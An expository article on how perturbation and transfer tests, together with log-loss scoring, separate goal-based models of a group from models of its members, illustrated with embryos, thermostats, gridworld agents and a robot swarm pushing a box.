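# Perturbation and transfer tests of agent-level predictions for multi-agent systems

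## What does it mean to predict a group's behaviour from a goal?

A multi-agent system is a collection of individuals that act in a common environment and affect one another, such as an ant colony, a jury, a fleet of warehouse robots, or several AI programs sharing a task. An agent-level model predicts the whole group's behaviour from a single goal and what the group can do and detect. A component-level model predicts the same behaviour from the members' rules or aims and how the members interact. Both kinds of model can fit a group's ordinary behaviour equally well, so researchers compare their predictions under changed conditions. In a perturbation test, they alter the system or its surroundings, for instance by blocking a path or removing a member, and record how the group responds. In a transfer test, they fit each model in one environment and score its predictions in a different one.

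### One kitchen, two models

An agent-level model of a small restaurant's kitchen on a busy evening might contain a single goal, which is that all the dishes for a table leave the kitchen together and hot, within twenty minutes of the order. To predict the kitchen's behaviour from this goal, the modeller must also list what the kitchen can do (grill, fry, roast, send someone to the shop next door) and what it can detect (the order tickets, the clock, an empty tray of potatoes). The predictions depend on that list as much as on the goal. For example, if a waiter loses a ticket and nobody can notice, the order goes uncooked. The model leaves out who does what, so it can't predict which cook is about to resign.

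A component-level model of the same kitchen might consist of three rules. The grill cook puts on a steak when the ticket comes up, the fry cook lowers the chips when the grill cook calls out, and the head cook sends the plates when both items are on the counter. The modeller needs to know every rule and who can hear whom. None of the rules is about serving dinner on time, but the model still predicts punctual dinners on an ordinary night, because following the rules produces them.

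If the fryer breaks, the agent-level model predicts that the plates will still go out, perhaps with roast potatoes. The three rules, taken literally, predict that the steaks will go cold on the counter. If the modeller gave the cooks aims instead of fixed rules, the component-level model might also predict roast potatoes, since a fry cook who wants to keep the job will look for another way to cook potatoes. A component-level model can therefore have quite intelligent components. It is component-level because its prediction comes from the members and their interactions, with no goal assigned to the kitchen as a whole.

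### Equifinality

The broken fryer has a famous precedent in embryology. In 1888 Wilhelm Roux used a hot needle to kill one cell in two-cell frog embryos, and the surviving cell grew into half an embryo. This fit the theory, held by Roux and August Weismann, that the egg contains an intricate structure which cell division parcels out, leaving each early cell able to make only its own part of the body. Three years later Hans Driesch tried a similar experiment on sea urchins, shaking two-cell embryos hard enough to kill one cell or separate the pair. He expected half a larva. The isolated cell at first divided as half of a normal embryo would, forming an open hemisphere, but by evening the rim had begun to bend inwards. By the next morning it had become a small but complete hollow ball of swimming cells, which then developed into a small but complete larva. Driesch later pressed eggs flat between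 glass plates so that their cells developed beside the wrong neighbours, and those eggs also produced normal animals.

Biologists came to call this equifinality, which means reaching the same end state from different starting points or by different routes. Driesch thought that no physical account could explain it and became a vitalist, holding that a soul-like factor steered the embryo with foresight of the finished animal. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy disagreed. In *General System Theory* (1968), he wrote that the initial conditions fix the final state of a closed system, so the final concentrations in a sealed reaction vessel depend on what the chemist put in. Open systems, which exchange matter with their surroundings as every living thing does, can reach the same final state from different initial conditions and in different ways. Von Bertalanffy argued that they must do so insofar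 as they attain a steady state. On his account, the sea urchin embryo can do this without breaking any physical law.

His treatment of animal growth shows how little a final state need imply about foresight. Let *l* be an animal's length, let *E* be the rate at which it builds tissue, and let *k* set the rate at which tissue breaks down. Then

d*l*/d*t* = *E* − *kl*.

Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, at the length *l*\* = *E*/*k*. Solving the equation for an animal that starts at length *l*₀ gives

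*l*(*t*) = *l*\* − (*l*\* − *l*₀)e^(−*kt*).

This second formula is a rearrangement of the first, which contains only present conditions, though it makes the animal's present length seem to depend on a final length it has not yet reached. Von Bertalanffy concluded that directedness towards a final state is another way of expressing ordinary causation.

Suppose *E* is 10 centimetres a year and *k* is 0.5 a year. The animal then grows towards 20 centimetres whether it starts at 2 or at 5. An observer who says "its goal is 20 centimetres" and an observer who uses the growth equation forecast the same final length from every starting length. If *E* is then permanently halved, the growth equation gives a final length of 10 centimetres, but the observer who relied on the goal still forecasts 20, which is twice the correct value. Changing the process therefore distinguishes the two observers' forecasts,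 which varying the starting length could not do.

Von Bertalanffy distinguished equifinality from two other things that people call purpose. One is direction that comes from a built-in structure, including feedback devices such as the governor of a steam engine. The other, which he called true purposiveness and thought characteristic of human beings, is behaviour determined by foresight of the goal. He had also hoped that equifinality would separate organisms from machines. According to *Equifinality*, a dictionary entry on Principia Cybernetica Web, computer models of such behaviour have since made that separation less clear.

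### Persistence and plasticity

Mid-twentieth-century philosophers wanted an account of goal-directedness that covered embryos and torpedoes as well as people, so it could not rely on conscious intentions. Lee and McShea (2020) trace the main proposals in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*. Gerd Sommerhoff argued in 1950 that a goal-directed system must be flexible, adjusting its behaviour to reach its target. In 1953, Richard Braithwaite identified such a system by its movement towards the goal under a variety of circumstances. Ernest Nagel later emphasised two properties, persistence and plasticity. Persistence is the tendency to return to a path towards the goal after a disturbance, as when passing whales draw a homing torpedo off course and it turns back towards the ship. Plasticity is the tendency to find a path to the goal from a variety of starting points, as when the torpedo can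 find the ship whether the crew launches it from the south or the west.

But a marble in a bowl has both properties. It rolls back if pushed up the side, and it comes to rest at the bottom wherever on the rim it is released. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) recounts that Nagel did not want to count the marble, so he followed Sommerhoff in adding a third requirement, orthogonality, which is meant to exclude processes that result from simple physical law. Okasha finds the requirement somewhat obscure. On the usual reading, the disturbance and the response that offsets it must be able to vary independently, so that the match between them depends on how the system is organised. In the bowl they cannot, because the marble's position and the slope beneath it fix the force that sends it back. Nagel's own example is the regulation of the water content of human blood at about 90 per cent.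 A loss of water and the kidneys' reaction to it are separate events, and a diseased kidney can fail to respond to the loss. The kitchen also meets the requirement, because a fryer can break without anyone lighting the oven.

Lee and McShea devised measures of persistence and plasticity. They scored persistence by how much more likely than chance an entity is to move towards the goal, rather than away from it, after a disturbance. For plasticity, they compared the length of the entity's path with that of a direct path to the goal, and measured how the excess grows with starting distance. They did not use arrival alone as the test because, without a time limit, even a random walk on a line or an unobstructed plane eventually reaches any given point. They applied the scores to bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and to a person following a heat gradient, and concluded that goal-directedness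 comes in degrees and that persistence and plasticity are partly independent. They set no threshold above which a system counts as goal-directed.

People can also pursue things that do not exist, such as the philosopher's stone, as Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959. From an alchemist's goal we can predict that he will buy a lot of mercury, but not that he will make the stone. Predicting the outcome also requires knowing what is achievable, which is why agent-level models include the group's abilities. A more recent proposal, Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, allows for giving up. It describes a goal-directed action as one that starts in relation to a goal, compensates for disturbances or switches to another strategy along the way, and ends in success, continued effort or coherent abandonment. The kitchen switches strategy when it roasts the potatoes,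 which is more demanding than rolling back to the bottom of a bowl.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies a person can use to predict how a thing will behave. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* reproduces much of his argument. From the physical stance, one predicts from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as with a rock sliding down a slope. From the design stance, one ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will work as its designer meant it to, which is how most people predict their computers. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs.

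For Dennett, a system that the intentional stance predicts reliably is a believer, and there is no further fact about whether it really has beliefs. He accepted that the stance fails under some kinds of change, just as someone who understands a computer from the design stance will fail to predict what it does when submerged in liquid helium. How much change the intentional stance can withstand is an empirical question for each system.

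Dennett's recipe doesn't restrict what the thing is made of, so one can apply it to a kitchen as easily as to a cook. The kitchen "believes" what its tickets and clocks show and "wants" the tables fed, so one predicts that it will do whatever serves that end. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) treats such descriptions as a modelling choice that compresses complicated behaviour to gain predictive power. One of its examples is a population of bacteria exposed to an antibiotic. Some cells take on the burden of making resistance mechanisms, which they share with their neighbours. Others lie dormant until the danger passes, and resistant cells often sit at the boundary, shielding those inside. This looks like a military defence, and an observer could predict it from the goal of keeping the colony alive. Evolutionary biologists assume much less in their models,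 where individual bacteria follow simple reactive strategies and the more successful strategies spread.

Hallgren also writes out a component-level model of a slime mould, a single-celled organism that finds the shortest route to food through a maze by growing a network of tubes. With ρᵢ for the density of living material in tube segment *i*, the model is

dρᵢ/d*t* = α(ρᵢ\* − ρᵢ) + β Σⱼ(ρⱼ − ρᵢ),

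where the sum runs over the neighbouring segments. The first term pulls each segment towards its own set level ρᵢ\*, which depends on the nutrients available, and the second lets material spread between neighbours. Nothing in the equation refers to the maze or to the length of a route. Yet when α and β are positive the network settles into the same final pattern from any starting pattern, which makes this another case of equifinality without a goal for the whole. When researchers cut the best route, the real organism quickly finds the second best. Whether the equation predicts that depends entirely on the set levels, and those the modeller has to supply.

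### Two senses of collective agency

In the behavioural sense, a collective agent is a group whose joint behaviour is well predicted by treating it as one goal-directed agent. This definition has a formal version in terms of causal models and interventions, but Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Most philosophers of joint action require more than prediction. For Michael Bratman, people act together when they have shared intentions, which can consist of ordinary individual intentions and attitudes whose contents interlock in the right way. John Searle holds that acting together involves a distinctive attitude, and Margaret Gilbert that it involves obligations or commitments to the others. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*,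 take a position between these accounts and the purely behavioural one. They define a collective goal as an outcome to which several actions, taken together, are directed, where some state, structure or situation coordinates the actions in a way that would normally help to bring the outcome about. Habit or biological function can provide this coordination without any intention. The definition therefore covers ants that tend a fungus garden, but it leaves open whether the ants, or the colony, have goals of their own. A perturbation test addresses only the behavioural sense, so a colony could pass it without any shared intention, and two friends who share an intention to walk to the station could fail it by getting lost.

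### The claim under test

Goals are easy to assign after the fact, and ordinary behaviour usually fits several of them. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which freshwater plankton move up and down in the water during the day. They might be keeping either the light or the oxygen around them constant, since the two vary together under natural conditions. Wright suggested adding artificial lights. Plankton that follow the lamp when the oxygen has not changed are tracking light, whatever benefit this brings them, which Okasha thinks is probably avoiding predators. The experiment separates two things that normally go together, and a test of a group's goal must also separate the goal from the usual means of reaching it.

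Dennett made a similar point when he compared a simple thermostat with richer systems. A thermostat regulates whatever its maker connects it to. He argued that a system with better senses and a wider range of behaviour, if placed in a changed environment, will detect the change and shift into a new state in which it operates effectively. This claim predicts behaviour that nobody has yet observed, so it can be wrong.

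Before the disturbance, the modeller fixes the group's goal and a list of what the group can do and detect, using undisturbed behaviour or independent evidence about the members' abilities. Otherwise, the modeller could explain any failure as a newly discovered inability and any success as a newly discovered goal. The experimenter then blocks the group's usual route to the outcome but leaves open at least one other route that requires only the listed abilities. The agent-level model predicts that the group will still reach the outcome. The component-level model predicts this only if the members' rules or aims would lead to that outcome in the new situation.

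## Which changes to the situation separate a goal model from a model of the parts?

Ordinary behaviour rarely shows which kind of model is right, even for a thermostat. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that the rule "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of what a thermostat does. The paper also simulates a triangle moving through a grid. One could say that the triangle wants to avoid walls, or that it turns right when there is a wall in front of it. The paper's calculation strongly favoured a rule over a goal, but the only goals it considered were four coloured balloons, so it did not test the goal of avoiding walls.

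### Many goals fit the same behaviour

A system's behaviour can also fit several different goals, as with the plankton. This is a standard difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, the practice of inferring a reward function (a numerical goal) from observed behaviour. The extreme case is a reward function that pays the same amount *c* at every step, whatever happens. If each step counts for γ times as much as the one before it, with γ between 0 and 1, then every possible course of action is worth

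*c* + γ*c* + γ²*c* + … = *c*/(1 − γ).

Every action is optimal under a constant goal, so the goal fits whatever the system does. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no series of experiments can rule it out. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score a goal by how much better than chance it predicts a system's choices. A constant goal scores zero because it predicts a random choice among all the available actions. By contrast, if goals can be about the system's own actions, such as "to do exactly what it did", every fixed pattern of behaviour gets the highest possible score.

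Other goals differ in substance but produce the same behaviour. Amin and Singh describe an agent that takes the shortest path to square *x* from wherever it starts in a maze. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps square *y* is also rewarding, though less so, and the agent passes through *y* whenever this adds no steps. Moving the walls can distinguish between these explanations. If the new walls put *x* at least 11 steps away and *y* at most four, and the agent goes to *y*, then *y* must be rewarding.

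Observing more behaviour in the original maze may not help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit equally well even with unlimited data. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states that infinitely many reward functions fit behaviour in a single task. In Amin and Singh's simulations, the best estimate from a single maze was still off by more than 5 points, on a scale from 0 to 10, for the reward of at least one square.

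Moving the walls of the maze distinguishes one possible goal from another. To distinguish an agent-level model from a component-level model, the experimenter needs a change after which pursuing the goal would lead to a different result from following the members' rules.

### Ten robots and a box

Suppose ten small robots have to push a heavy round box across a hall to a lamp. The box is taller than the robots, so a robot behind it cannot see the lamp. All ten run the same program. A robot wanders until it sees the box, drives up to it and looks for the lamp. It pushes if it can't see the lamp; otherwise it moves round the box and tries again. Each robot also has a small light, the same colour as the lamp, that its program never switches on.

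The hall is fictional, but the program follows one that Chen, Gauci and colleagues gave to 20 real robots in *Occlusion-Based Cooperative Transport with a Swarm of Miniature Mobile Robots* (2015). Those robots, each about 7 centimetres wide, pushed round, triangular and rectangular boxes to a red cylinder within 15 minutes in 43 of 45 trials.

In the open hall, an agent-level model with the goal "box at the lamp" and the component-level model both predict that the box will reach the lamp. The component-level prediction follows from geometry. Let *a* and *b* be the ends of the stretch of the box's edge from which the lamp can't be seen. Chen and colleagues showed that robots spread evenly along this stretch, each pushing straight inwards, produce a combined force perpendicular to the line *ab* and proportional to its length. They proved that if the box is convex (has no notches or hollows)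 and the robots adjust their positions instantly, this force always moves the centre of the box closer to the lamp.

Suppose a wall between the box and the lamp hides the lamp from every side of the box, but has a gap at one end that the box can pass through. No robot at the box can see the lamp, so all ten push, from all sides. The stretch without a view of the lamp is now the entire edge, so its two ends *a* and *b* are the same point, the line between them has no length, and the combined force is zero. Ten robots would never spread out perfectly evenly, so the box would jerk about, but the component-level model predicts that it will stay roughly where it is. Chen and colleagues wrote that their program cannot deal with obstacles that hide the goal.

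The agent-level model predicts that the robots will detour through the gap, because they can push the box in any direction, drive to the gap and signal from there with their lights. An experiment by Chen and colleagues provides independent evidence that the robots can push the box in any direction. A person steered an extra robot, disguised as the goal, through a corridor with corners. The pushing robots, with their program unchanged, followed it to the destination with the box in all 20 trials.

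A modeller could spoil the comparison by adding "cannot move the box unless the box itself hides the lamp" to the list of abilities. This would copy the members' program into the agent-level model, which would then predict the same stall.

### Obstacles, failures and changed environments

When an obstacle appears, the modeller changes only the set of open routes in the agent-level model and keeps the goal and the list of abilities. In the component-level model, the modeller keeps every robot's program and recalculates what each robot will see and touch. The test can't distinguish the two models if the wall is too low to hide the lamp or stands out of the way, because both then predict arrival, or if the wall has no gap, because both then predict failure.

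A successful detour would count against this program as a description of the robots, but other programs also predict detours. In *Occlusion-Based Object Transportation Around Obstacles With a Swarm of Miniature Robots*, Queiroz and MacRae (2026) simulated robots with one extra rule. A robot that loses sight of the goal can stop, take on the goal's colour and serve as a stand-in for it. A chain of these stand-ins leads the box round a corner. In an open hall, robots with and without the extra rule delivered the box in every trial, so success there could not distinguish even these two component-level models. Round one corner, ten robots with the extra rule succeeded in 94 per cent of trials. Queiroz and MacRae did not test robots without the extra rule behind a wall, so the original program's stall remains a prediction.

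The agent-level model and the extra rule both predict success at a single corner, so we need a different wall to tell them apart, such as one that the box can pass on either side. A second open route should not hinder a group that pursues the goal. Under the extra rule, however, stand-ins can appear on both sides at once, and the pushers then slide the box back and forth between them. In the simulations, 20 robots got the box past such a wall in 76 per cent of trials, compared with 94 per cent on a course with two corners, where the shortest route was about twice as long. When a guide robot followed a single planned route past the two-sided wall, the robots succeeded every time, so they had the strength and space to do it.

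When parts fail, the agent-level model keeps the same goal, but the modeller has to reduce the group's listed abilities, since seven robots push less hard than ten. The model still predicts arrival if the remaining abilities are sufficient. The component-level model omits the failed robots and keeps the programs of the rest. Removing three of ten robots in the open hall would not separate the models, because the other seven still push from the correct side and both models predict arrival. Queiroz and MacRae's groups always succeeded in the open, whether they had five members or 30. Removing nine would not separate the models either if one robot cannot move the box, because both would predict failure.

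A failure is more informative if it makes the robots' program work against the task. Suppose a fault stops five of the ten robots from recognising the lamp, so they push wherever they meet the box. If these five start on the lamp's side, they push the box away from the lamp about as hard as the other five push it towards the lamp, and the component-level model predicts that the box will stall. The agent-level model predicts that the box will reach the lamp, provided that the healthy robots can shove the faulty ones aside.

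An experimenter can also combine a loss of robots with an obstacle. In Queiroz and MacRae's simulations, groups of five robots got the box round the corner in only 4 per cent of trials, because often just one or two robots were pushing while the others searched for the box or acted as stand-ins. Two robots were enough to move the box, so the group could in principle have posted one at the corner and pushed with four. An agent-level model that assumes the group can do this wrongly predicts success.

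The third kind of change is to the environment of the whole run, such as the floor, the lighting or the shape of the box. The modeller keeps the goal in the agent-level model and checks whether the group can still achieve it. The component-level model keeps the same programs, but their effects may change. Swapping the round box for another convex one would not separate the models, because the program moves any convex box to the lamp. But Chen and colleagues drew a box with a notch in it. Robots that push wherever the goal is out of sight would, from some angles, move this box away from the goal.

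The goal model and the model of the parts may still make the same prediction for a box with notches. In Queiroz and MacRae's open hall, 20 robots delivered boxes shaped like a plus sign, an L and an H in at least 96 per cent of trials. The experimenter therefore has to work out what both models predict for a particular box before choosing it.

Moving the lamp also changes the environment, but it can't separate the models because both predict that the box will follow the lamp. The trial can still show whether the goal is the lamp or the corner where the lamp usually stands.

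### Turning the prediction into a claim that can fail

Fixing the goal and the abilities before the trial still leaves room to excuse a failure. If the box stalls, a defender of the goal model can say that the wall was unreasonably long, that the robots needed another hour, or that they would have learned eventually. The experimenter can rule out these excuses by also fixing the range of changes, the time limit and whether the robots may relearn.

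The goal needs a precise description. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese wants that piece or any cheese, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or only to claim it. Its ordinary behaviour may fit all of these goals. For the robots, "the box touches the lamp" is precise enough. The goal must also be one that the group could easily fail to reach. MacDermott and colleagues widened a target in a small grid from one square to as many as four and scored behaviour that was optimal for each target. The score for pursuing the target fell as the target grew, because more behaviours would have reached it. In the extreme case, such as Rajcic and Søgaard's example of a mouse next to a black hole, every behaviour ends in the same place, so arriving there is no evidence of a goal.

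No group reaches its goal under every conceivable change, so the experimenter next has to specify the range of changes, including how long the walls may be, how wide the gap is and how many robots may fail. The experimenter also has to set a required success rate, since even a good group will sometimes jam the box in a corner.

The time limit should be long enough for the detour but short enough that a randomly jerking box is unlikely to drift out from behind the wall. Chen and colleagues' robots took 220 seconds on average to deliver the round box in the open arena. They took between 649 and 1,086 seconds to deliver the same box when following the human-steered robot through the corridor. Under the 15-minute limit used in the open arena, the slowest of those successful runs would have counted as a failure.

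Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues for obtaining the list of abilities. Everitt's team first measures what a system can do in controlled settings, then works out the best behaviour possible with those abilities. Without such measurements, a failure is ambiguous. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a single language model that had to reach a target square in a grid. Its moves became less accurate as the grids got larger and had more walls. The researchers caution that even a system pursuing the goal may fail consistently because its abilities are limited.

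Finally, the experimenter has to say whether the members may readapt (relearn or re-plan) after the change. The ten robots have a fixed program. If an engineer saw them stall and installed the stand-in rule overnight, the next day's detour would be the engineer's doing. People learn, so a test on a human group might allow readaptation for a stated period. The component-level model must then describe how the members learn. Otherwise the test unfairly favours the agent-level model, because it compares a group that has relearned with a component-level model of its old habits.

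For the robots, the finished claim might be that all ten, running their present program, will get the box to touch the lamp within 20 minutes in at least nine out of ten trials. This would apply to any single wall that hides the lamp from the box and leaves a gap twice the box's width at one end. Repeated trials in which the box stalled would refute the claim.

### Routes and familiar situations

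This claim concerns only where the box ends up, which a model can predict correctly while getting the route wrong. Chen and colleagues used their geometrical model, a component-level model, to calculate the path of the box in each trial. Only some of the calculated paths came close to the real ones, partly because real robots get in one another's way. The model did better on the general pattern, in which round boxes went almost straight to the goal, triangular ones curved, and the paths of rectangular ones spread widely. It also predicted arrival correctly in nearly every trial.

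An agent-level model often doesn't specify the route. Orseau and colleagues remark that someone who says a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why its path is a parabola. Adding the assumption that the group takes the shortest available route makes the prediction more specific and easier to refute. Chen and colleagues' boxes travelled between 9.5 and 32.6 per cent further than necessary on average, depending on their shape. Routes can therefore distinguish the models even in an open hall. For a triangular box, the component-level model predicts a curved path, while the shortest-route assumption predicts a straight one. A curved path would count against that assumption, but the box would still have reached its destination, as the agent-level model predicts.

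The test situation also has to differ from those used to fit the models. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal may predict behaviour when conditions change, while a spurious one predicts it only in familiar conditions. In Arghal and colleagues' experiments, the result depended on which change they made. When they rotated or mirrored the grids, or swapped the start and the target, the language model did about as well as before. They also built grids in which it needed a key to open a door on the way to the target. It collected the key every time, which fits both "get the key" and "reach the target" as goals. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the language model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs.

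Rotating the robots' hall would be just as uninformative as rotating the grids, since neither the program nor the goal refers to compass directions. A wall is a new situation only if the modeller fitted the models to data without one. If the fitting data already include many successful detours round similar walls, a tally of past results will predict the next detour as well as either model.

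## How are the two models scored against each other fairly?

A group rarely does the same thing every time. If a box stalls behind a wall in eight trials and reaches the lamp in two, any prediction of a single outcome will sometimes be wrong. Researchers therefore have each model assign a probability to every outcome before the trials, and they score those probabilities afterwards, usually with log loss. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that gave arrival a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11 when the box arrives and 2.30 when it doesn't.

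Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain that log loss is strictly proper. If the box arrives with probability *q*, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is *q* itself, so a modeller gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging. Other scores are proper too, and they can rank two imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is. If nine of ten boxes arrive, a forecaster who said 0.99 every time has a total log loss of 4.70, and one who said 0.7 does better, with 4.41. The Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome, reverses the order, giving 0.98 to the first forecaster and 1.30 to the second, because log loss rises much more steeply for confident mistakes. A model that gives an outcome zero probability receives an infinite log loss if that outcome happens, so even a modeller who is sure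 the box will stall should leave some probability for a lucky drift.

*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always including log loss, partly because it translates into probabilities. If one model's total loss is 3 lower than another's, it assigned the observed outcomes about 20 (e³) times as much probability. Someone who initially thought the two models equally likely should favour the better one by about 20 to 1.

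### One path, two descriptions

Orseau and colleagues used this reasoning to judge whether the triangle in their grid was better described by a rule or by a goal. They called a system described by a rule from inputs to outputs a "device", and a system described by what it optimises an "agent". Since the observer doesn't know which rule or which goal is the right one, the calculation averages over many of each. For a path with inputs *x* and moves *y*, the two averages are

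*M*_d(*y* | *x*) = Σ_d *w*_d · *d*(*y* | *x*)  and  *M*_g(*y* | *x*) = Σ_u *w*_u · π_u(*y* | *x*),

where *d* runs over the rules, *u* runs over the goals, π_u is the behaviour expected from goal *u*, and each set of weights *w* adds up to 1. Devices and agents each start with a probability of one half. The halves cancel in Bayes' rule, leaving

P(agent | path) = *M*_g / (*M*_d + *M*_g).

A device in the grid can detect only what is in the cell in front of it (six possibilities) and its own last move (four). A rule assigns a move to each of the 24 resulting situations, so there are about 280 trillion possible rules. The calculation also allows for errors and updates its probabilities as the path unfolds. The first time a situation arises, each of the four moves has a probability of ¼. After *n* identical moves in that situation, the same move has a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 4), so six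 identical moves in a row have a joint probability of 1/84.

An agent has one of four goals, each a coloured balloon. For each goal, the program works out the best moves from every cell. It assumes the agent takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and averages over all error rates ε from 0 to 1.

| Path | Device loss | Agent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
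| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Switching goals on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 |

The gap in loss of 6.85 for the straight path gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favor of an agent. The agent description can also fit better when the path is not efficient. On another path, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and the agent description had the lower loss, 72.04 against 83.53.

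The result for the fourth path depends on whether the agent model lets the goal change. Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1), but did not allow the devices to change rules partway. Without goal changes, the agent loss is 92.14, and the odds shift from roughly 700 trillion to 1 in favor of an agent to about a trillion to 1 in favor of a device.

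The formula also assumes that every path comes from one of these devices or agents. When the triangle made 100 random moves, the device loss was 141.64 and the agent loss was 144.11, which gives the device description a probability of 0.92. But giving each move a probability of ¼ would have produced a loss of 138.63, which is lower than both, so one model can score well against the other and still predict worse than guessing.

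Each of these scores covers one path of one system on one map, and the experimenters chose the moves. They did not block a route or move a balloon to see what the triangle would do. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) argues that any notion of goal-directedness requires considering what the system would have done in other circumstances, which a single path cannot show. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) says that Orseau and colleagues tried the method only in small grids.

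### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues modelled imperfect behaviour with a level of competence, where Orseau and colleagues had used an error rate. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), starts from a goal *U* and supposes that a system chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β*v*), where *v* is the action's value for reaching the goal. When β is 0 the system chooses at random, and when β is very large it almost always takes a best action. Among all behaviours that achieve a given average success, this one is the most random (it has "maximum entropy"), so it assumes as little as possible about the system beyond its goal and its competence. In step-by-step decision problems, the score is

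MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ_D ( ln π_β(*D*) − ln(1/|*D*|) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual behaviour, π_β(*D*) is the probability the goal model assigns to the system's choice at decision *D*, and |*D*| is the number of options. The score is how much the goal reduces log loss compared with random guessing, at the best-fitting level of competence.

The paper's example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best goal model assigns that move a probability of 0.8, and the model's average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always went away from it, because the measure ignores whether the system pursues the goal or avoids it.

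Unlike Orseau and colleagues' method, MEG gives a graded score for a particular goal and assigns lower probability to mistakes that lose more utility. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions. A goal that the system cannot affect always scores zero.

However, MEG doesn't settle which of our two kinds of model is better, because it compares a goal's predictions only with random choice. In an open hall, the ten box-pushing robots would score well for the goal "box at the lamp", but their program would predict the same success. MacDermott and colleagues also computed MEG only for familiar conditions and left interventions to future work. Computation is a further difficulty for groups. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice whose choices depend on each other, and point out that the standard method for solving such problems takes exponentially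 more computation as the number of possible decisions grows.

### Thirty trials with the box

We can score the agent-level model directly against the component-level model for the box-pushing robots. Suppose an experimenter runs ten trials with the wall, ten with three robots switched off, and ten with the lamp moved. Before the trials, the modellers write down their probabilities of arrival. The component-level forecast for seven robots is a little lower because they may run out of time.

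| Change | Agent-level forecast | Component-level forecast | Arrivals in ten trials | Agent-level loss | Component-level loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 18.63 | 5.45 |
| Three robots off | 0.9 | 0.8 | 8 | 5.45 | 5.00 |
| Lamp moved | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Total | | | | 27.33 | 13.70 |

With the wall, the agent-level loss is −2 ln 0.9 − 8 ln 0.1 = 18.63. Over all thirty trials, the component-level model's loss is 13.63 lower, which gives odds of about 830,000 to 1 in its favour. Almost all of this comes from the wall, which alone gives odds of 9⁶, or 531,441 to 1. The other two changes together multiply the odds by only 1.56. An experimenter who had used all thirty trials to move the lamp would have found the models tied, so the separate scores for each change are more informative than the total.

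The odds also depend on how confident the forecasts were. If the modellers had written 0.7 and 0.3 for the wall, the same ten trials would have given odds of only about 160 to 1. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the trials are independent. If a slight slope in the floor largely decided the outcome of every wall trial, ten trials would provide little more evidence than one, and a single stall gives odds of just 9 to 1. Varying the wall and the starting positions guards against this.

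### Weak and strong rivals

The agent-level model would have done much better against a weaker alternative. The weakest sensible one is a no-change baseline, which predicts that the box will follow the same path as before. That path runs into the wall and ends where the lamp used to be, so the baseline might give arrival probabilities of 0.1 in the wall trials, 0.9 in the missing-robot trials and 0.1 in the moved-lamp trials. Its total loss is then 31.73, compared with 27.33 for the agent-level model, which wins by 81 to 1 despite being badly wrong about the wall. If the experimenter had only moved the lamp, the agent-level model would have won by 43 million to 1. That result would only confirm that the robots respond to the lamp, because the robots' own program predicts the moved-lamp trials exactly as well as the goal does.

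Biologists have faced the same problem when predicting how cells respond to experimental changes in their genes. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models on cells in which the activity of two genes had been increased at once. All seven had larger errors than a baseline that added the effects of the two single changes. Some of the models had looked better in earlier publications, partly because those comparisons were easy. In one of them, the linear model used for comparison seems to have predicted no change for any gene that was not altered in its training data. A newer model, *OCCAM* (2026), has the best average in 8 of 12 comparisons with other trained models, but in only 6 of 12 once the simple baselines are included.

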